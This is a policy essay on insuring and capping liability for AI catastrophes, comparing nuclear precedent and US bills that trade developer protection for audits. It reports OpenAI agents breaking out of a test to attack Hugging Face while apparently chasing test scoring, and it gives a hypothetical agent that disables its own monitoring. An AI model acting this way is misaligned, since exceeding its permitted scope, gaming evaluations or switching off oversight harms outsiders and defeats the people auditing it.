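*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes covering losses in three tiers. Private insurers would pay first, followed by the industry itself, mainly through a mutual insurance company that frontier AI developers would own jointly. The government would cover any remaining losses. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market, and other contributors work for insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all the contributors endorse every claim.

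Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They expect policies for AI agents to reach limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They do not propose an amount for each tier, so the figures in this table are only an example. In the example, insurers provide $1 billion, six developers provide $15 billion, and the government pays the rest, up to a total of $200 billion.

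| | $10 billion disaster | $100 billion disaster | $500 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Six developers together | $9 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Government | nothing | $84 billion | $184 billion |
| No one | nothing | nothing | $300 billion |

The government's tier makes the most difference, and the nuclear precedent for it is weaker than the report by Trout and colleagues suggests. They describe the Price-Anderson Act as a three-tier scheme whose last tier the government covers, but for large reactors that tier is now only a promise by Congress to act. If an AI law copied the present rule for large reactors, victims of the $100 billion disaster would have a right to $16 billion, and the other $84 billion would depend on a vote in Congress.

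Catastrophe bonds could add to the industry's money. Investors might put $500 million into an account and receive high interest, but lose the money if a defined disaster happens. Because the cash is already in the account, this cover is reliable but expensive. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover against cyberattacks.

The main reason to set up a scheme early is that insurers may withdraw suddenly after a disaster, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear something similar after an AI disaster. In their worst case, about $100 billion of direct damage grows into several trillion dollars of lost output, partly because insurers withdraw. That figure is very uncertain, but a withdrawal is plausible because insurers are already writing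 AI exclusions without a disaster.

Congress then created a terrorism programme that the report calls a "straight subsidy", citing evidence that it made companies less careful. A government that backs AI developers could avoid this by charging a premium and demanding security measures in return. The government could also help insurers set prices. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

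### What six developers would owe

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, far fewer than the 95 reactors whose operators would share the cost of a nuclear accident. If there were six such companies, each would owe $2.5 billion to raise the same $15 billion, or about $33 billion to raise $200 billion.

| | 95 reactors, $15 billion | Six developers, $15 billion | Six developers, $200 billion |
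|---|---|---|---|
| Owed by each | $158 million | $2.5 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Share of the pool that the one at fault pays | 1.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Money left if one cannot pay | $14.8 billion | $12.5 billion | $166.7 billion |

A $33 billion premium would be large but not absurd for a company like Anthropic. The Common Dreams article reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The company would therefore still owe roughly $41 billion a year after a disaster, so a premium payable over several years would be more realistic than one due at once.

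With only six members, each would have much more reason to be careful. Suppose a safety measure costing $10 million lowers the yearly chance of a $15 billion accident at one developer by half a percentage point, which saves $75 million a year on average. The developer's own share of that saving is $12.5 million, so it would pay for the measure. With 95 equal members, its share would be about $790,000, which is less than the measure costs.

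Members of a small mutual would also gain more from monitoring each other than members of a large one. If a $3 million inspection lowered a rival's yearly chance of such an accident by 0.2 percentage points, each of six members would save $5 million a year, so any one of them would be willing to pay for the whole inspection. With 95 members, each would save only about $316,000. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pay for shared research.

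AI developers may be less willing than reactor owners to let each other inspect their operations. A utility reveals little of commercial value when a visitor from another plant watches its control room staff, but AI developers compete on how they train their models, and an inspector from a rival could learn their best methods. The mutual would probably need its own permanent staff, with strict limits on what they could pass on. Six competitors that meet to agree on standards might also agree on rules that keep newcomers out.

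If developers shared a $15 billion pool equally, a seventh developer would owe about $2.1 billion, which a start-up could not pay. The mutual could instead charge by revenue or computing power. But a start-up with a 1% share would then pay only 1% of the pool's costs for a disaster it caused, so it would have hardly more reason to be careful than a reactor owner has now.

The most serious weakness of a small pool is that its members could fail together. If one of six goes bankrupt, a sixth of the money disappears, and the bankrupt company may well be the one that caused the disaster. The others would be in trouble too if the public turned against AI or a regulator stopped similar models. A single technical flaw could also affect several developers that use the same methods. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so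 one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. These risks are a strong argument for collecting some of the money in advance, whereas nuclear retrospective premiums are collected after an accident.

### Which events count, and who pays

A nuclear incident is fairly easy to recognise because radioactive material escapes from a known site with a known operator. But an AI model can cause harm far from its developer, through people the developer has never met. Reddy points out in a short essay that if a model's answers contribute to a biological attack through several intermediaries, victims may struggle to prove that the model caused their injuries.

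Two draft laws from July 2026 define a covered event differently. The first, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), is a model state bill written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Harm to people or property can be added up over twelve months. The developer is strictly liable for events above the threshold, while victims of smaller events have to rely on ordinary law.

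The second, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines a "critical safety incident" to include events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. This broad definition suits a duty to report, but an insurer could not pay a claim until somebody had suffered a loss.

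#### Stolen weights

Suppose thieves copy a developer's weights and later use the model to shut down a power grid. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that the developer should pay for the damage if its security was inadequate, because nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties when their security is inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's bill is stricter, since it has no exception for theft, however good the developer's security was.

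Theft also makes it hard to say when cover should end. A reactor's insurance can end once the radioactive material is gone, but nobody can be sure of recovering stolen weights, because the thieves may have copied them. An insurer might want to limit its cover to a few years after the theft, but victims of a later attack would then have to seek compensation from the developer itself.

#### A customer's modified model

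Some developers publish their models' weights so that others can adapt them. Suppose a small company downloads such a model, removes its safeguards and sells the result, which then causes $10 billion of damage. Under Tsalidis's bill, the original developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm for five years after the release. The small company pays nothing under the bill unless it also counts as a frontier AI developer, though other laws could still make it liable.

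Making the original developer pay gives victims a better chance of compensation, because the small company might have only $20 million. It also gives the developer a reason to think about misuse before a release that it cannot undo. But the company that removed the safeguards has less reason to be careful. Trout's proposal for exclusive liability has the same weakness. To remedy it, Trout and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the developer could pay the victims and then recover what it can from others at fault. Tsalidis would allow such recovery between developers but would void contracts that make customers pay on a developer's behalf.

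The parties may also be in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be clearly liable, while the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled. An American fund would have to decide whether to pay patients abroad.

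#### A criminal user

A criminal might use a model through the developer's own service to plan a cyberattack. The developer can watch for this and block the account, so there is a good case for making it liable if it ignored obvious signs. Strict liability would make the developer pay even if the user had hidden his purpose well. Insurers would find this risk hard to price because it depends on what criminals decide to do.

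The law also has to account for how much the model contributed. The Frontier Act excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk if people could find it elsewhere in substantially similar form. This limit is sensible because a model that repeats a page from a public textbook has added little to the danger, while one that corrects a criminal's mistakes step by step may have made the attack possible.

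#### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In this case OpenAI should clearly pay, because it had built the agents and was running them itself.

The breach killed nobody, and nothing made public suggests damage near $1 billion, so it would probably fall below the threshold for a covered event in Tsalidis's bill unless a court treated Hugging Face as critical infrastructure. It could still meet Trout's definition, as an event that could easily have caused catastrophic losses. OpenAI would then owe Hugging Face compensation without proof of carelessness, though the sum would probably be small compared with any cap.

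Ordinary AI insurance might not have paid either. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. That purpose would not include breaking out of a test and attacking another company.

### Losses that nobody could compensate

Some experts fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. No fund could compensate for that, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such a risk. A much smaller catastrophe could also prevent compensation if it destroyed the courts, banks and public finances needed to provide it.

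Payments before a catastrophe could still influence developers, which is the main attraction of a fee for each training run. The fee is hard to set because no record of past events can establish how likely a training run is to cause a catastrophe. At $5 million per life, the value the Congressional Budget Office used in its nuclear estimate, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would represent a loss of $1,700 trillion. A developer should then pay $1.7 billion for a training run with a 1 in a million chance of causing this loss. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the fee should be $170 billion, which would amount to a ban.

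A regulator faces the same uncertainty, but it can refuse permission without first agreeing on a price. For this reason, the Common Dreams article argues that only licensing, testing before release and the power to halt a project can deal with existential harm. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurance could still help control this risk indirectly, by covering smaller disasters with similar causes. For example, an insurer that had to pay when AI agents escaped from a test would press developers to prevent such escapes, including any that could do much more harm.

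### The case against a cap

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of uninsurable ones. When a model causes a harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. As Trout summarises it, the court would have to estimate how closely the two risks are related. In a simple version, the punitive damages would be:

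(chance of the disaster × its cost) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 1 in a million chance of a $10 trillion disaster and a 1 in 100 chance of a $50 million accident. The average loss from the disaster is $10 million, which equals the average loss from a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion. Punitive damages of $1 billion after the smaller accident would therefore make the developer bear the disaster risk in advance. A liability cap of $500 million would prevent this, as would a ban on punitive damages like the partial one in the Price-Anderson Act.

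Trout has four objections. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Smaller accidents that reveal the larger risk may be hard to find. Juries would estimate the probabilities inconsistently. Developers might respond to such an unpredictable threat by hiring better lawyers instead of making their models safer.

The third objection is the strongest. If the chance of the disaster in the example were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would rise from $1 billion to $100 billion. But Trout's fee depends on the same unknown probability. An advantage of his scheme is that experts estimate that probability once for everybody, before anyone has been hurt, while Weil's has the advantage of penalizing a developer whose conduct has already proved dangerous.

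The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for uncapped liability on more traditional grounds. It compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when people take care. It adds that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratories, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. These are good arguments for strict liability, but they are less relevant to whether liability should be capped, since the Price-Anderson Act combines a cap with a waiver of defences after a severe accident.

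A better argument against a cap is that AI developers have not needed one, whereas utilities in the 1950s said they did. Anthropic told investors that its insurance might not be enough, yet according to Bloomberg Law, its share offering reportedly drew orders for about six times the number of shares available. This suggests that developers can raise capital without a cap. It does not show that the danger to other people is small, because investors risk only the money they put in.

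Making developers liable also has support in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes a similar view among some people in government and industry, who oppose a liability shield on the grounds that the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead free some developers from liability for critical harms.

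Defenders of a cap can reply that unlimited liability gives victims little if the developer has no money. Tsalidis's bill does not require insurance. The table shows what victims of a $100 billion disaster would receive under three rules, depending on the developer's assets. It assumes a $16 billion fund paid for by insurers and the industry, and leaves out the developer's own payments into that fund.

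| | Developer with $2 billion | Developer with $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, no insurance | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| $16 billion fund, liability capped at that amount | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| $16 billion fund, unlimited liability above it | $18 billion | $46 billion |

Victims do best under the third rule, whichever developer is at fault. The developer with $30 billion also keeps a strong reason to prevent the largest disasters, a reason the cap would weaken.

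Trout objects that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability. That would be true if developers had to insure their whole liability. But an insurer that sells a $1 billion policy owes at most $1 billion, even if a court orders the developer to pay $100 billion. Drivers commonly buy insurance with a limit below what they could owe after a serious crash.

His other objection, that very high liability mainly reduces activity, is harder to answer. If developers trained fewer powerful models, the public would lose benefits as well as risks, and whether it was worse off overall would depend on how dangerous the missing models would have been. If a developer would abandon a model because it might have to pay for the harm the model caused, that harm may well outweigh the benefits. But a developer earns only part of what a useful model is worth to the public. A new medicine, for example,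 is worth more to patients than the company that helped discover it can charge. Unlimited liability could therefore stop some models that would have done more good than harm. A government worried about this could pay for the benefits directly, for instance by funding medical research, and leave the developer liable for the damage.

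## Making protection for AI developers depend on verified safety practices

None of the main American laws and bills on frontier AI now gives developers liability protection in return for safety practices verified by an outsider. Two bills offered protection to developers that published safety documents, without requiring an outside check. The laws and drafts that do require outside checks appear to leave developers as liable as before. California's legislature came closest to combining checks with protection, but removed the protection before passing the bill.

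### Protection for publishing documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a duty to disclose how they train their models. The shield covers only mistakes that reach a client through a licensed professional. For example, if an AI product gave a doctor a drug dose that was ten times too high and the doctor prescribed it, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

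The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) requires a developer, to qualify for protection, to publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the product's training data, test results and limits, and the model specification contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer must also tell professionals about the product's known failures. The model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of other companies, which is a low standard if the others publish little.

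The bill assigns nobody to check these documents before the product goes on sale, so the first examination would be by a court, after somebody sued. The developer would lose its protection if it had been reckless, or if it discovered a serious new fault and caused the harm by not updating the documents within 30 days. It is sensible to require that the missed update caused the harm, because otherwise a developer could lose its protection over a paperwork error that hurt nobody.

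As the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) states, the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". It would not apply to a cyberattack on a power grid, for example. But if a patient's losses were $4 million and their doctor could pay only $1 million, the patient would go without the other $3 million. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

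The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which OpenAI backed in April 2026, deals with much larger losses. It would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met the publication requirements and was careless but not reckless could therefore cause a $10 billion disaster and owe the victims nothing, even if it had $30 billion in assets. The bill has apparently not passed.

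Neither bill requires the developer to carry insurance or pay into a fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, victims give up claims above the cap but can draw on about $16.3 billion below it.

### How California's protection disappeared

California's SB 813 began as a bill about occupational therapists' patient records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the protection for developers shrank from one version to the next:

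1. Certification was a defence to liability. If the model had a valid certificate when the injury happened, the developer could defeat the claim.
2. Certification created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A claimant could still win by proving that it had not.
3. The bill offered neither.

Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps none of the liability protection. It makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show the audit to a jury as evidence of care, but a court would probably have allowed that anyway, since many courts treat compliance with safety rules the same way. An injured person could also use an audit that found faults as evidence against the developer.

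The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments of AI risk. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria that auditors must meet to become independent verification organizations, but it does not require any developer to undergo an assessment.

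Audits might still save developers money on insurance. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider a customer's audits when deciding what to cover. An insurer that trusted an audit could lower the premium without any change in the law.

### Checks without protection

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, contains the most detailed system of checks. It would apply in full to a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Such a developer would have to hire a federally licensed, independent verification organization. This auditor would see unredacted records, cover models that the company uses only internally, and report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend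 the model.

A developer that refused access or misled the government would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The developer would also have to explain what it planned to do about the auditor's recommendations. The bill sets no fine for rejecting them, but later regulations could require action.

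The FRONTIER Act does shield the auditor from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, people could sue it only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Someone who had lost only a home or a business could not sue the auditor. This protection is reasonable because, without it, an auditor with $20 million in assets might refuse to examine a model that could do $10 billion of damage.

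The immunity also removes one reason for the auditor to be thorough. The bill instead relies mainly on the threat of losing the auditor's licence. The government must revoke the licence if models the auditor verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor recommended an adequate remedy and the developer ignored it.

In the few lawsuits that the bill allows against auditors, courts would apply state law "unless such law is inconsistent with or preempted by Federal law". This wording is broader than the 1988 nuclear provision's, so it would probably avoid a dispute like the one over radiation limits that has divided the appeals courts.

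Developers would gain some relief from state regulation, because states could not impose new duties on them to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. But the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence. A state law that made developers strictly liable for disasters would probably survive too, since it concerns none of those three subjects.

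Illinois also chose audits. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any serious departure and assess the company's internal controls, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its description of SB 315 mentions no liability protection. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and by July Governor Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it.

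So OpenAI supported an audit requirement that came without the protection it had wanted in April. This suggests that legislators may not need to offer a liability cap to win large developers' support for audits. But an annual review of a company's own plan costs a large developer very little, so legislators might need to offer a cap to win support for stricter checks.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to pass technical tests and that the government should block models that fail. The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress is narrower, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal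 judge that the model might soon cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The summary mentions no protection from liability.

President Trump and six technology companies signed a looser agreement at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The agreement is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

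| Law or proposal | Protection for the developer | What the developer must do | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Publish documents and keep them current | A court, after the harm | Protection ends if a late update caused the harm |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Act | Immunity for critical harms | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Mainly a court, after the harm | Protection ends |
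| SB 813, first AI version | A defence to liability | Obtain a certificate | A private certifier that the state designates | The certifier withdraws the certificate |
| SB 813 as signed | None | Nothing, as audits are voluntary | An auditor, if the developer hires one | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Follow a published plan and accept audits | A licensed auditor | Fines, or suspension for an imminent catastrophic risk |
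| Illinois SB 315 | None reported | Follow a published plan and accept audits | An outside auditor | The auditor reports it |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Test models, publish plans, report incidents | Registered evaluators | A judge can halt a model that poses a severe near-term risk |
| White House accord | None reported | Set up internal controls and hire an auditor | The external auditor | No legal penalty |

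### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets in January, so sponsors of the RISE Act and the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce them.

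Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is already revising it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict, and would add audits for developers whose AI systems help build new models. Lau and colleagues don't mention any liability protection in her version. The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders that is lobbying the new majority, has called for AI liability rules.

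Mandatory audits are therefore more likely than before the election, and a shield for developers is probably less likely. Either would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which Democrats could not reach without many Republican votes. States may act sooner, because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

### What an auditor can establish now

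In a letter opposing a California bill on AI auditors, the state's Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures, professional rules and resources. These groups represent companies that would face the audits, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also saw the lack of a framework for auditors as the main obstacle.

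Auditors can nevertheless already check several things that matter:

| Subject | What the auditor can do | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Security | See who can copy the model's weights, and hire hackers to try | Whether the hackers could get in |
| Incidents | Compare internal logs with reports to the government | Whether the company left out anything in its logs |
| Test results | Run a sample of the tests again | Whether the company reported its scores accurately |
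| Published plan | Compare the dates of tests and releases with the plan | Whether the company did what it had promised |

These checks show whether a company is honest and keeps its promises, but a company can follow a weak plan perfectly. The FRONTIER Act would therefore have the auditor judge whether the plan itself is adequate. Under the bill, protection against catastrophe is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

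That standard is lenient if read literally. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The average loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. The auditor would also need to know that the chance was 10% and not 0.1% or 60%, and nobody can yet measure it that precisely.

#### Why good test results do not prove safety

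Suppose an auditor asks a model for help with an attack 3,000 times, and it refuses every time. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If users made 100,000 such requests a day, up to 100 could succeed. This estimate holds only if the users' requests resemble the auditor's, and real attackers keep inventing new ones.

Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a single run in which the model helps with an attack is enough to show that its safeguards can fail.

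Test results also depend heavily on how the tester sets up the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a reasoning test in the foundation's standard set-up (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The model scored 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing the information it works with. An auditor who tested for a dangerous ability in only one set-up could badly underestimate it.

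The tests can become too easy. METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach, measures AI systems by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The best model it had tested had already reached about that level.

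Some systems may also try to find out how a test is scored instead of doing the task. METR concluded that this seemed to be the main aim of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A system that succeeded could earn a good score without being safe. Trout and colleagues add that AI agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so a system that passes may still occasionally fail in serious ways.

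#### Comparison with a reactor review

Engineers who review a reactor can calculate how much heat its fuel will give off after a shutdown and how much water must flow to remove it. They can then test whether the pump delivers that flow. The reactor will work in much the same way for decades, and a containment building limits the damage if the engineers have missed something.

An AI auditor cannot make a comparable calculation, because nobody can yet work out from a model's weights what the model will do in every new situation. The developer may replace the model within months, and customers may connect it to tools that the auditor never saw. If somebody steals the weights, nothing comparable to a reactor's containment building limits the harm.

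In 1957 experts also disagreed widely about the chance of a reactor accident, but the government still licensed reactors and protected their owners. Uncertainty therefore does not rule out licensing AI developers. However, an AI licence would be much weaker evidence of safety than a modern reactor licence, which is a reason to offer less protection with it.

### A conditional cap worked through

A legislature could build a scheme on the things auditors can already check, above all whether a developer is honest about its own results. It might work as follows:

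1. A developer needs a licence to train a model above a set amount of computing power. To get one, it must publish a safety plan, pass a security review and buy insurance for catastrophic losses.
2. Insurers and an industry fund together can pay $16 billion after an accident, as in the earlier example. The developer's liability stops at that amount.
3. An auditor inspects the developer twice a year and can also arrive unannounced.
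4. The regulator fines the developer for ordinary breaches, such as a late repair, but the cap stays in place.
5. If managers knowingly hide a serious fault from the auditor or regulator, the developer loses the cap for any accident that the fault causes.
6. The fund pays victims in every case. The regulator then recovers the money from a developer that has lost its cap.

The insurance should come from a company that the developer does not control. Trout would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A captive would merely move the developer's money from one account to another and would have little independence to demand better safety.

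Suppose a licensed developer has $60 billion in assets. In March, a test shows that its AI agent switches off its own monitoring in 1 run out of 200. In October, the same fault leads to $40 billion of damage. The table shows what would follow if the developer had reported the fault and was repairing it on schedule, if it had reported the fault but missed the repair deadline, or if its managers had deleted the test result.

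| | Reported, repair on schedule | Reported, repair late | Deleted the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pays victims | $16 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Developer pays victims | nothing | nothing | $24 billion |
| Developer repays the fund | nothing | nothing | $16 billion |
| Fine | nothing | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Victims go without | $24 billion | $24 billion | nothing |

The last row shows that victims do better if the developer lied, because only then can they collect above the cap. The legislature could cover losses above the cap with taxpayers' money. It could instead leave every developer liable above $16 billion, but that would remove the reward for honesty, which is that somebody else bears those losses.

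#### Whether the threat would work

Suppose repairing the fault would cost the developer $500 million, mostly because it would delay a product. If the developer hides the fault, there is a 1% chance of the $40 billion accident, and an 80% chance that investigators would then discover the deleted result. The risk of losing the cap therefore costs the developer $320 million on average, so hiding the fault would still be cheaper than repairing it.

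Now suppose the auditor has a 25% chance of discovering the deletion before any accident, and the fine is $1 billion. This adds $250 million to the average cost of hiding the fault, bringing it to about $570 million, so the developer does better to report it.

Under the FRONTIER Act's limit of $1 million a day, hiding one result for 200 days would bring a fine of at most $200 million for a single violation, or $50 million on average. The total would be $370 million, too low to change the decision in this example. Frequent audits and large fines would therefore matter about as much as the cap.

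A developer could also avoid running tests so that it had no results to hide. To prevent this, the licence would have to list the tests every developer must run, and the law would have to treat skipping one as concealment. Managers might still take the risk if they expected to leave before any accident. Criminal penalties would apply to them personally, as they can to employees of the Department of Energy's contractors.

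### Where the scheme could fail

#### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

SB 813 lets auditors accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their own auditors. Making the fee independent of the result removes the direct reward for a favourable assessment, but an auditor with six customers of equal size would still lose a sixth of its income if an unfavourable one drove a customer away.

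The bill's supporters can reply that an auditor that missed a serious fault could lose its licence and, with it, all six customers. That threat is strong once a fault is discovered, but an auditor may expect most faults to stay hidden. Anthropic's June framework suggests a better answer, which is to pay evaluators from public money or a common pool. If the regulator also assigned the auditors, developers could not choose a lenient one. Some auditors might still be lenient with a company they hoped to work for later.

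#### Rules that favour large companies

A $20 million annual audit programme would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 20% at one that earns $100 million. The cap also helps large companies more, because a start-up with $50 million can't lose more than that anyway, while the developer in the example avoids a bill of $24 billion. Large companies may influence the rules too, since SB 813 requires the state to consult engineers from competing AI companies.

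Supporters usually answer that their rules apply only to the biggest developers. This protects start-ups, but it can also leave out dangerous developers. The FRONTIER Act requires assessments every six months only for companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a developer that had spent $30 billion on its models but sold nothing yet would be exempt. Anthropic's framework avoids this mistake because, according to Baker Botts, it covers companies that train very large models and meet either a revenue or a spending threshold.

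#### Rules that go out of date

The length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, it would grow almost threefold between audits six months apart, and about fifteenfold between the signing of SB 813 and January 2028, the deadline for California's criteria for independent verification organizations.

The FRONTIER Act has some good answers to this. An auditor would have to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer held, and would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. But the government could only raise the amount of computing power above which the bill's rules apply. It would need a new law to lower that threshold, even if better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

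A ban on concealing worrying results from auditors would stay useful longer than a list of required tests, because it would not need updating as models' capabilities change. Whatever a model can do, a manager who deletes a worrying result knows that the auditor would have wanted to see it.

#### Developers who stay outside

A voluntary scheme would probably attract the developers that need it least, because a careless company has more to lose from an audit than a careful one. The licence in the worked example is compulsory for this reason, but it would need serious penalties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for a large developer that never filed the disclosure statement it needs to operate would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year.

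Foreign developers are harder for American law to reach. A company with no office or property in the United States can publish a model's weights online for Americans to download. Supporters of licensing can reply that most businesses use AI through large cloud companies, which are subject to American law. A law could stop those companies from offering unlicensed models, or make them liable for any damage those models cause.

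Criminals could still download the weights and run the model. If they used it to cause a disaster, victims would need the fund just as much, even though the model's developer had never paid into it. Compensating them from the fund would make licensed developers pay for damage done with the model of a rival that had avoided every audit. If the fund excluded such attacks, victims could collect only from the criminals.
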